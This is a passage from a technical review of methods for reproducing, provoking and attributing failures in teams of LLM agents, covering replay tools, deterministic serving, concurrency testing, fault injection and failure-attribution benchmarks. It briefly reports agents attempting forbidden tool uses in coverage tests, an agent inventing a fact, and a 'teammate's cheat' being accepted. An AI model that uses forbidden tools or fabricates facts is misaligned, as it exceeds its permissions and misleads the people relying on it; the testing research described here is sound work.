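Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 200 web tasks, such as finding a fact online or changing something on a website. They ran each task once with each of three toolkits for building teams of agents (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run at which somebody could have corrected the error, creating a dataset called SymFail. The researchers then repeated each failed run three times from the beginning and three times with SymTrace,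 which replayed everything before the marked step.

| | Complete rerun | Replay, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all runs | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three runs | 41.42% | 52.43% |

If every failure had an 80.78 per cent chance of returning in each replay, it would return in all three about 52.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. On that assumption, a failure would appear at least once in three replays more than 99 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to repeat a replay that runs without the failure before deciding that the failure has gone. The same calculation for complete reruns gives 31.4 per cent, well below the observed 41.42 per cent, so some failures must return in nearly every rerun and others only rarely.

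### Why didn't every failure return?

The replayed steps were not the problem. All 6,159 of them matched the record exactly. Luan and colleagues give three other explanations:

- **Little to replay.** In 71 per cent of cases, the failure came so early that SymTrace replayed only two or three events. Replay raised the reproduction rate by about 10 percentage points in these cases, and by about 26 points when it covered at least nine events.
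- **Live results after the cut.** In one case, three identical replays led to three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because it had received too many.
- **Mistakes by the judge.** A language model decided whether the same failure had occurred. An audit of 72 decisions suggests that 3 to 7 per cent were wrong or doubtful, which could explain about a third of the missing 19 points at most.

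### Repair or luck?

Replay also makes it easier to test a repair, because everything before the repair stays the same. Luan and colleagues used software to look for a suspicious step in each failed run. They then replayed the run up to that step and told the agent what seemed to be wrong. One such intervention repaired 20.15 per cent of the failures, while up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90 per cent. Replaying to a random step and giving only general advice repaired 3.73 per cent, so most of the benefit came from choosing the step and describing the problem, though the experiment didn't separate their effects.

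A complete rerun can succeed even when the original fault remains. In one task, the agents had to find out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. In a rerun, they gave the correct answer, 30 per cent, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

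These runs were much simpler than a job with fifty coding agents. Example traces contain only one to three calls to outside services. In one of them, the address of an online shop was still a placeholder, so the agents could not have reached the shop. All tests also used a single model, so the percentages may not carry over to other teams.

### Parallel workers and missing changes

Luan and colleagues report no runs with workers acting in parallel. SymTrace checks a replay against the recorded order but lets the agent software decide which agent acts next. With fifty agents, the replay would probably end early. Recorded answers arrive immediately, so an agent that originally waited two minutes for the model could overtake the others, and SymTrace would stop when a request came out of order. A replay tool for parallel agents would have to hold each request until its recorded turn, much as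 rr switches threads at recorded points.

A replay can also fail to reproduce changes outside the agents' software. Suppose the engineer replays the run until just before A saves its work, then lets it continue live. During the replay, SymTrace returned the recorded message that B's save succeeded, but the file store never received the rename. The function is still called `load_user`, so A's code works and the failure does not recur.

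To prevent this, the engineer has to restore a copy of the files from that moment, or reset them and redo the earlier changes. SymTrace doesn't do this automatically. Its evaluation included every failure, whether or not the live part depended on such changes, and 70 of the 200 tasks involved changing something.

Replaying a run cannot undo its effects on the outside world, such as a sent email. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) examined 317,296 points at which the logs of 5,540 agent runs could be cut. Software could rebuild the agents' recorded state at every cut. But 11 per cent of the cuts fell between a model request and its answer, so the run could not safely continue. At another 38 per cent, it could continue only if the software reused a recorded result instead of repeating the call. Nakajima also checked 121 runs that had branched off from earlier ones. The copied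 records were intact, but the check did not cover the hardest case, because none of the branches involved an action with outside effects.

### Testing a code change against an old failure

SymTrace uses recorded results up to a single point in the run and live ones after it. Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose, for each call, whether to replay it or run it live. The developer marks the calls to record, and Chronicle saves their inputs and outputs with details such as the model version. It can then replay the model's answers while running a tool live with new code.

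In one example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of a stock. The tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a new safety check, Chronicle replays the model's original request but runs the tool again in a safe copy of the trading system. The old tool makes the bad sale again, while the repaired tool blocks it. A test that replayed every result would return the recorded sale with or without the check, so it would not show whether the check works.

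Chronicle gave the expected verdicts on all six recorded failures in its benchmark. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51 of them and missed 141, but none of the missed changes allowed the original unsafe action. Of the missed changes, 110 made no difference with the recorded input, so no test based on that recording could have caught them. A tool that passes these tests can still fail in situations that weren't recorded.

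The six failures had three steps each and used simulated models, so they are weak evidence about parallel agents. Chronicle also can't record tool calls that run at the same time. It identifies a call by its name and how many times that name has occurred, so it can't detect a change in order if the counts stay the same. If an agent sent live traffic to a database before creating it, as in Khan's LangGraph test, Chronicle would identify the calls just as it would in a correct run.

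Recording added only 23 microseconds per call, so it is at least unlikely to disturb the timing.

### Resuming a run after a crash

*Durable execution* engines, such as Temporal, DBOS and Restate, use a record to finish interrupted work. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that after a crash they rerun the program from the beginning and return recorded results for the calls that had finished. When the program reaches a call with no recorded result, it continues live. Replay works only if the program issues the same commands in the same order. A developer can mark a code change as compatible with an old record, but the engine can't check whether it is.

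Khan, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, argues that this requirement limits how well the engines suit agents, because models don't repeat their answers. A team can avoid much of the problem by recording each model answer as the result of an outside call. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a test in which the testers replaced the process running a Temporal run while the run was waiting for a person's approval. The new process rebuilt the run from the record and finished it without asking the agent to decide again.

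A crash is harder to handle when it comes after an action but before the action is recorded. If the system sends an email and crashes before saving the result, the record doesn't show whether the email still needs to be sent. *Nexus* (2026) notes that Dapr Workflow, another such engine, may run an action more than once, so Dapr's documentation recommends actions that are safe to repeat. Nexus itself doesn't automatically repeat an action that may already have run if repeating it would be unsafe.

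The world may also have changed while the run was down. If agent A resumes after an hour with its recorded copy of the helper file, the time between its read and its write has grown by an hour. *Mnemosyne* (2026) includes a plan based on outdated information in its tests with Temporal and concludes that the application is responsible for catching such a plan.

### Matching requests to the record

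Replay tools differ in how they match a new request to a recorded one. Nakajima's ActiveGraph, described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), computes a short code, or *hash*, from the whole model request, including the prompt and tool definitions. Changing one word of the prompt changes the hash, so ActiveGraph finds no recorded answer.

*Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes AgentRR, which records a person or model performing a task so that the same or another model can use that experience to do a similar task later. This can make an agent more consistent, but it isn't meant to reproduce a failure. It is still an open question whether the record contains everything a later run needs.

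| Tool | Main purpose | How it matches a request | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymTrace | Reproduce a failure up to a chosen step | Position and full content | Stops if the order or a prompt changes before that step |
| Chronicle | Test new code against an old failure | Name and number of earlier calls with that name | Misses some changes of order |
| ActiveGraph | Rebuild a run or branch off from it | Hash of the whole request | Finds no answer if the prompt changes |
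| Temporal, DBOS, Restate | Finish a run after a crash | Position in the sequence of commands | Cannot replay code that issues commands in another order |
| AgentRR | Reuse experience | A model applies the recorded experience | The record may leave out something important |

When diagnosing a failure, it is safer for the replay tool to return a recorded answer only if the prompt is unchanged. Otherwise, an engineer who edits a prompt could get the model's answer to the old version.

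### Making the model repeat itself

Before the cut, replay never calls the model, so the model doesn't need to repeat its answers. After the cut, the model answers live, and its answers can vary with the number of other requests on the server. With *deterministic serving*, the same request gets the same answer however busy the server is.

The usual method is the fixed order of additions that Thinking Machines Lab used. It requires *batch-invariant* versions of the server's *kernels*, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. The fastest order depends on the batch size, so a fixed order is slower. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second with the serving program SGLang. The method also slows down requests that don't need repeatable answers. With 11 requests in progress, SGLang normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only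 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

Three newer systems reduce this cost:

- **LLM-42** generates tokens at normal speed, then checks them in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs from the check, the server goes back and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, the total was 911 tokens per second.
- **CoRun** processes each prompt alone and, while generating the answers, fills every batch with dummy entries up to the same size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, report 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than with batch-invariant kernels, which in their tests cost up to 74 per cent of normal speed. But CoRun wastes most of its work when few requests are active. With a single request and more than 64 places in the batch, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels.
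- **Vosti** chooses its kernels in advance and comes with a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, scheduling and caching don't affect the results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, report that it generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It remains slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and runs on only one GPU.

An existing deterministic mode may also fail to produce identical results with some models. Qin and colleagues compared a model's scores for possible next tokens when the server processed the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 209 or 447, depending on the kernels used for one part of the calculation. A team that needs exact repetition should therefore test the mode with its own model.

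Turning on deterministic serving after a failure makes the live part of a replay repeatable, but doesn't reproduce the original answers. To reproduce those, the server must already have been deterministic during the failed run, which customers of a hosted model usually can't arrange. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, repeated its answers exactly. For hosted models, the tool measures how often a replay leads to the same action.

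The agent's tools also have to return the same results as in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that recorded tool results are not enough once an agent makes different requests, so the engineer needs a rule for requests with no recorded result. Live tools avoid that problem, but their answers may have changed since the original run.

There are also reasons to leave deterministic serving off. The same fifty agents could overload a server that produces a third fewer tokens per second, which would change the failure under investigation. When an engineer tests a repair, several varied answers give a better idea of how often it will work than one repeatable answer, which shows only one way the model might respond.

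### What one replay proves

A replay that fails in the same way proves that the recorded answers, in the recorded order, are enough to cause the failure. It doesn't show how often that order occurs or whether other orders also fail. Nakajima gives an example in which the order matters even though no two components write to the same place. In a version of that example with agents, a reviewer starts when agent A finishes and notes whether agent B has finished too. The note depends on which agent finished first, but replaying one log always produces the same note.

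A repair can pass such a replay and still leave much of the fault in place. Suppose B lists the existing calls to `load_user` when it reads the code and updates only those calls when it saves. The engineer adds a program that, immediately before A saves, checks the helper file and corrects the function's name. The two agents' reads and saves can interleave in six orders.

| Order | Before the repair | After the repair |
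|---|---|---|
| A reads, A saves, B reads, B saves | Works | Works |
| A reads, B reads, A saves, B saves | Breaks | Breaks |
| A reads, B reads, B saves, A saves | Breaks | Works |
| B reads, A reads, A saves, B saves | Breaks | Breaks |
| B reads, A reads, B saves, A saves (recorded) | Breaks | Works |
| B reads, B saves, A reads, A saves | Works | Works |

Replaying the recorded order suggests that the repair works. But in two other orders, A saves its new call after B makes its list and before B renames the function, so B never updates that call.

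The engineer can test the four middle orders with the recorded model answers, because both agents read the same code in all of them. In the first and last orders, one agent reads code that the other has already changed, so its recorded answer no longer fits and a live model has to supply a new one.

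## Can the failure be provoked on purpose?

Replaying the recorded failure of the renamed function tests only one order of the agents' reads and saves. In the example with six orders, the repair failed in two that nobody had recorded. Programmers traditionally look for such orders by *stress testing*, running a program under heavy load for days and hoping that a harmful order turns up. *Controlled testing* relies less on luck because a test tool takes over the *scheduler*, the part of a system that decides which thread runs next, and uses it to try a different order in each run.

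### Orders with few forced switches

CHESS is a Microsoft tool that Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues describe in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (2008). It runs the same test many times in different thread orders, with only one thread active at a time. Each thread continues until it finishes or has to wait, except at a few points where CHESS forces a switch to another thread. CHESS tries the orders with the fewest forced switches first, because most concurrency bugs seem to need only a few in the right places to appear.

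With no forced switches between agents A and B, one finishes before the other starts, and the program works. A single forced switch allows two more orders. In one, A reads, B reads and saves, and then A saves. In the other, B reads, A reads and saves, and then B saves. Both expose the original fault, and the second also exposes the fault that remains after the repair. The recorded failure needed two forced switches, so CHESS would have found the problem before it reached that order.

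Limiting the number of forced switches rules out more orders in longer runs. Two agents with ten reads and ten saves each can mix their 40 steps in about 138 billion orders. Only 40 of these orders need at most one forced switch, and 762 need at most two.

A test of a Microsoft library got stuck overnight after passing for months. CHESS found a deadlock after trying 6,737 thread orders in just over 20 seconds, and could then reproduce it reliably. Across eight systems, it found 27 bugs, 25 of them previously unknown. Months of stress tests had missed 21 of the 25. The other four had caused occasional failures that nobody could explain, and CHESS reproduced these with fewer than ten threads and two forced switches between threads. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that two threads are usually enough to trigger this kind of bug.

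CHESS needs every run to start from the same state and receive the same inputs. If a run departs from the order CHESS is replaying, CHESS retries and, if that fails, continues from the point of departure, which leaves some orders untested. Agents that use a live model would probably depart from the planned order in most runs.

### Random priorities

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes *probabilistic concurrency testing* (PCT), which chooses orders at random in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug. PCT depends on the bug's *depth*, the smallest number of ordering conditions that guarantee the failure. The late correction has a depth of 1, because agent C only has to start before B's correction arrives. The broken call to `load_user` has a depth of 2, because A must read before B saves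 the rename, and B must save before A does.

To look for bugs of depth *d* in a program with *n* threads and *k* steps, PCT works as follows:

1. It gives each thread a random priority.
2. It picks *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
4. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the original ones, so the other threads overtake it.

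Each run then finds a given bug with a probability of at least

1/(*n* × *k*^(*d* − 1)).

For a bug of depth 2, the factor 1/*n* is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and 1/*k* is the chance that the change point falls on the right step.

The renamed function has two agents and four steps, so the guaranteed minimum chance of finding a fault is 1 in 8. The real chance of finding the original fault is 1 in 4, because either agent can start, as long as the change point falls between that agent's read and its save. After the repair, the program breaks only if B starts, which lowers the chance to exactly 1 in 8.

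Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs a million times with each of three methods. The table shows how often four of the bugs appeared.

| Program | Heavy load | Random pauses | PCT | PCT's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (physics simulation) | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0.002% |

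The guarantee describes the worst case. The real chance of triggering a bug was often far higher because the same bug can have several opportunities to occur in a program. In the queue, PCT's chance of triggering the bug even rose as the number of threads grew from two to 65. In Barnes, the chance was slightly below the guarantee because the tool sometimes changes priorities to stop a thread from waiting forever.

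### How many runs would agents need?

In the earlier model, each agent carries out ten operations. Counting each operation as one read and one save gives 20 steps per agent. For a bug of depth 2, PCT's guarantee then works out as follows:

| Agents | Steps | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 in 80 | 239 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 in 8,000 | about 24,000 |
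| 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |

Testing two agents therefore takes much less work than testing twenty, provided the engineer knows which two to test. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and 239 runs for each pair would total 45,410, more than testing the whole team would take. A record of which agents read and changed the same files narrows the choice. If only ten pairs shared a file, 2,390 shorter runs would be enough.

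The guarantee also assumes that the program carries out the same steps in every run. A live agent may read three files in one run and eight in the next, so the formula only roughly estimates how many runs are needed.

### When recorded answers are valid

Replaying recorded model answers makes it practical to test this many orders. If a live run takes 40 minutes, trying 6,737 orders one after another would take 187 days. With recorded answers, each run mostly reads and writes files, so it may take a fraction of a second.

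The scheduler can be fairly simple, because the harness or the file store can hold each tool call until its turn. But the scheduler would miss changes an agent makes through a general command line.

As in the example with six orders, a recorded answer is valid only if the agent reads what it read in the original run. If it reads something different, everything the agent did later in the recording may be wrong too. The test software therefore has to check each model request against the record, as SymTrace does, and stop or call the live model when they differ.

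This restriction is less of a problem for stale reads and lost updates. In both, the agent acts on data from before the change, so its recorded answer remains valid until it saves. Recorded answers are much less useful when the failure depends on how an agent responds to something new, such as a teammate's cheat that was accepted.

If the software calls the live model, it can save the new answer and reuse it whenever another order leads to the same request, so the search needs fewer live calls as it proceeds. But the model could have given a different answer each time. Any failure found this way shows that the team can fail, but an order that succeeds with the saved answers could still fail with others.

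### An AI agent that chooses the order

CHESS and PCT don't know what a program is meant to do. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, use an AI agent to work out which orders are likely to cause trouble. Their tool tests ordinary programs with several threads:

1. It runs the program and records which threads access which shared data.
2. The agent reads the relevant code and proposes possible bugs.
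3. For each one, the agent writes a plan with a few events that must occur in a certain order and, if necessary, the values that certain variables must have.
4. A scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and makes all other choices at random.
5. If nothing fails, the agent checks whether the planned order occurred, then revises the plan or drops the idea.

One of the bugs was in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. The main thread found no blocks of code left, but before it set a flag recording this, another thread added a block. The flag was then wrong, so the program skipped a safety check and crashed. The first plan produced the wrong flag but no crash, because the other thread corrected the flag before the program used it. A second plan, which also controlled when the program used the flag, caused the crash.

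On a benchmark with 1,500 planted bugs, REINS found 769 in up to five hours per program. The best conventional tool found 731, and two versions of PCT found 413 and 489. Zhang and colleagues ran each tool only once, so REINS's 38-bug lead over the best conventional tool is weak evidence that it is better. REINS also found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed three of them.

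REINS needs fewer runs than other tools but takes more time. On 52 smaller programs, each bug it found took no more than about 100 controlled runs, while other tools sometimes needed thousands. But the agent's reasoning made REINS 100 to 1,000 times slower, with a median of about seven minutes per bug. REINS also did worse than the best conventional tools on some programs where a bug appeared only if a variable reached an unusual value.

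On five versions of a video encoder, REINS found 68 bugs with the record from the first step and 41 without it. An agent with the same scheduler but no set procedure found 46, and random scheduling found 30.

A similar tool for agent teams could read a trace, find that A and B both used the helper file, and schedule A's save for after B renames the function. Nobody appears to have built one yet. REINS works only with threads that share memory, and it detects a bug only if the program crashes, hangs or fails a built-in check, so a lost update would often go undetected.

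### Adding delays and faults

A simpler method is to inject faults into a running team of agents at chosen points. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, which adds such faults to an existing agent system and marks them in its OpenTelemetry traces.

| Where | What the tool can do |
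|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay or drop them, or cut them short before sending |
| Tool calls | Delay them, report a missing tool or a timeout, or return a malformed result |
| Model calls | Delay them, report a request limit, a timeout or a network error, or return a malformed answer |

Seyedghorban and colleagues added a single one-second delay to runs of ChatDev, a team of agents that designs, writes and tests software. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition. A delay in a model call lengthened the runs by 48.1 seconds on average, with a median of 13.9. A delay in a message lengthened them by 59.2 seconds on average, with a median of 6.6. In a simple two-agent system, the same delays added 1.05 and 1.3 seconds.

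Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that small delays can cascade through a long series of conversations. But ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the increase, because the model gives different answers each time and a few extra messages can take far longer than a second. Comparing two sets of undisturbed runs would show how large that variation is.

A one-second delay would also do little to provoke the collision over `load_user`, since A already takes two minutes between reading and writing. The tool could instead hold back one of A's saves for 28 minutes while the other 49 agents carried on, which would raise the chance of a stale read from 1.2 to about 17 per cent. Holding the save until a particular event occurs, as REINS does with threads, would be more reliable than any fixed delay.

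Faults in messages can be more damaging. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in 15,882 runs. They delayed some messages, removed parts of others, replaced some with old versions and dropped some. About 80 per cent of the runs failed, but that figure overstates the harm, because for some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if the evidence for it had not arrived.

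Team design made a large difference. When the evidence could also reach the final agent by a second route, 53 per cent of the disturbed runs succeeded, compared with about 3 per cent in the two designs without one. Being able to look again also helped. In one group of 110 runs that lost a tool's result, the agents later received another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

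Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 21 per cent gave no immediate sign, but the share was 76 per cent when part of a message was missing. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each planned fault had taken effect, and in 318 of 16,200 planned runs it hadn't, because the run ended too early. Counting those runs would have made the teams look more robust than they were.

*MCP-Injector* does something similar for tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), it chooses faults with a seeded random generator, so an engineer can repeat the same schedule. The model's answers can still differ between runs.

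Deliberately causing a fault shows what happens after it, but not how often it occurs in normal use. An engineer who drops a message and reproduces the original failure has found one possible cause. Only a record of the original run can show whether a message was missing then.

### Which parts have the tests reached?

A failure can also stay hidden because no test uses the part of the team that contains the fault. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn a team's design into a checklist of every agent, every tool an agent may use, every tool it must not use, and every route by which one agent can hand work to another. A language model then writes user requests meant to trigger each item. It gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each one on what the agents did.

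Across ten agent systems, the tests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which doesn't match its detailed results. The tests also got agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test series only once, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini and simulated tools, so other teams could get considerably different rates.

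Even a complete checklist of this kind would not cover timing. If A reads the helper file and B renames the function, the test covers both tool uses regardless of which happens first. To cover timing, the checklist would need a separate entry for each order of every pair of conflicting steps.

Burckhardt and colleagues measured something similar for the work-stealing queue, which had 168 possible pairs of events. Stress testing covered no more than 20 per cent of them in 8,192 runs, while PCT eventually covered them all. *ConCovUp* (2026) uses AI agents to write tests that reach more pairs of accesses to shared memory. On nine software libraries, it achieved average coverage of 68.1 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for an ordinary Claude Code agent. The same measure could work for a team of agents, with reads and saves of shared files replacing memory accesses.

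### Failures that need many agents

Some failures occur only in large systems but don't require an unusual order of events. Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) call the faults behind them *scalability bugs*. These faults stay hidden in small and medium-sized systems, and testing at full size is difficult and expensive. *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022) collects more than 350 of them from ten widely used distributed systems.

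One scalability bug in the database Cassandra delayed the messages that machines send to show they are still running, so machines declared healthy ones dead. The delay came from a calculation that each machine had to do when others joined or left, which took much longer in a large cluster. If the time for such a calculation grows with the cube of the number of machines, going from five machines to fifty makes it take 1,000 times as long. No test with two machines would reveal the problem, whatever order their steps occurred in.

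*ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) looks for these bugs on a single computer. It first analyses the program to find code whose running time may depend on the size of the system, then runs many copies of the real software side by side. Normally, the copies would compete for the processor and memory, causing delays that a real cluster doesn't have.

To avoid this, ScaleCheck replaces a processor-intensive calculation with its saved result and pauses for as long as the calculation would have taken. Using an earlier version, Leesatapornwongsa, who calls this a *processing illusion*, fitted 500 machines onto one, reproduced six known bugs and found two new ones. Stuardo and colleagues later reached 512 machines on a computer with 16 processor cores.

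This technique should suit agents because they spend most of their time waiting for a model on another computer. A test could replace each model call with the recorded answer and a pause of the recorded length, then run fifty workers on one machine. Testing the orchestrator is even simpler because it requires no live workers. An engineer can send it fifty recorded reports and see what it drops.

Recorded pauses would hide an overload of the model service, because they don't get longer when more agents send requests. The test needs a simulated service with the real limits on requests and connections, like the one in Agyemang and colleagues' experiment. They point out that popular agent toolkits treat the model service's capacity as unlimited. A test that did the same would miss the failures they saw with 11 agents.

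### Simulating the whole system

*Deterministic simulation* controls the order of steps, injects faults and runs at large scale. The best-known example comes from FoundationDB, a distributed database whose developers built a simulator before the database itself. The simulator runs a whole cluster inside a single-threaded program, with a simulated network, disks and clock. It chooses the order of events and adds crashes, lost connections and slow disks at random.

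All random choices come from one starting number, the *seed*. If a run fails, developers can repeat it exactly by using the same seed and the same version of the program, without a recording of every event. The simulated clock can also skip waiting periods, so hours of operation may take only minutes.

FoundationDB's developers could do this because they designed their software for the simulator from the start. The simulator can't test outside software that doesn't run under its control, and it can't reliably find performance problems. For a team of agents, the most important outside component is the model. With a live model, the same seed no longer guarantees the same result, so the simulation needs recorded answers, a simple program that imitates the model, or a server that always gives the same answer to the same request.

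The agents' surroundings need to be simulated too. Files are easy to copy and reset, but Lyu and colleagues point out that other things agents work on, such as a live Kubernetes cluster, can't be copied or made to hold back changes. A simulated cluster avoids the risk to real users, but it has to behave like the real one in the ways that affect the failure. In Khan's test of ToolNode, the error appeared only when the simulated tools ran at different speeds.

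### Recognising the failure

A search through thousands of orders helps only if software can tell which runs failed. The renamed function is easy to check for, because the program breaks when a test calls the missing function. To detect a lost update, the engineer needs either a test of the feature that disappeared or a rule about the agents' reads and saves.

*S-Bus* (2026) gives one such rule. A race occurs if two agents read the same version of an item and both save changes based on it, without the second rereading it after the first saves. Software can check this from version numbers alone. The rule catches lost updates, but it would miss the broken call to `load_user` if A read the helper file and saved its new code in another file. Catching that case requires comparing everything an agent read with what had changed by the time it saved, as the detector in *Verified Detection and Prevention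 of Concurrency Anomalies* does for stale reads.

Rules of this kind also report harmless conflicts. In Khan's editing job, only about 30 per cent of the stale reads affected a decision. Judging whether the final result makes sense is harder, and the language models that *S-Bus* used as judges agreed with each other only moderately. An engineer could use the version check to pick out suspicious runs, then apply the program's tests to those.

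Most of the necessary parts therefore exist, but in separate tools. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model with fixed answers and checks the resulting traces automatically, which makes tests of the surrounding software repeatable. SymTrace can replay a run up to a chosen step, and llmmas-otel can delay a chosen call. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that current agent-testing frameworks offer only limited support for controlling or replaying random behaviour. No published system appears to search the possible orders of a team's tool calls as CHESS and PCT do with threads.

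## Can the responsible agent and step be identified?

An engineer can start from the trace of the failed run and try to work out what went wrong, instead of searching through thousands of orders. *Failure attribution* means naming the agent responsible for a failure and the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Researchers are testing whether language models can do this.

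### From types of failure to single steps

MAST, whose link to concurrency Yang and colleagues and Khan dispute, is a taxonomy that sorts failed runs into 14 types. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that MAST's developers used grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from the data instead of starting with a list. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that they derived the types from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* puts the whole collection at more than 1,600.

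*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST's labels describe a whole run, so they can't be used to identify which step went wrong. A label also doesn't prove that the problem it describes caused the run to fail, because MAST's developers found that failures to check the work also appear frequently in successful runs.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether the agent and step responsible for a failure can be identified. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents doing research tasks such as finding facts online. People designed the teams by hand in 58 of the runs, and a program assembled them in the other 126. Experts discussed each trace until they agreed on one agent and one decisive step, but they didn't rerun anything to check. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best early accuracy at identifying the step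 was about 14 per cent.

### How accurate is attribution in 2026?

Newer methods do better by narrowing what the model has to judge. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) traces information backwards from the wrong answer, selects up to four suspicious steps, and asks a model which repair would have made the run succeed. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) retrieves suspicious steps from a long trace and compares them with the instructions the agents had received. This comparison shows whether an agent made an error or followed a bad instruction.

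| Study | Failed runs | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, teams designed by hand | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, teams assembled by a program | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
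| Zhang and colleagues | LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |

Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps. The teams in Who&When have about four to six agents on average. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the runs by hand-designed teams but the right step in only 6.9 per cent, so it often named the right agent but the wrong step. In LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3 per cent of the time. That strategy would not work with fifty similar workers, because no role would stand out as most often at fault.

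The responsible step seems harder to find in long traces. Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, and half continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five older methods found the right step in 30 to 36 per cent of the Who&When runs but in only 3 to 13 per cent of the LongRCA Bench runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) suggests that models stop looking too early. On 50 failures with a median of 286,000 tokens of records, prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to keep looking for unexamined evidence raised its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed causes and false alarms, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply letting it continue raised the score to 0.479.

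Incomplete records also limit accuracy. Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably from these traces. They collected 220 failures with complete traces and had an AI agent diagnose them, giving it the correct answer to each task. It named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it named the right step in 17 per cent.

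### How reliable are the correct answers?

People also disagree about the decisive step. When two annotators for LongRCA Bench independently read the same trace, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a model that chose another defensible step would still count as wrong.

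Some disagreements about which agent or step is responsible come from how responsibility is defined. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until it missed the error, while Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that invented the fact.

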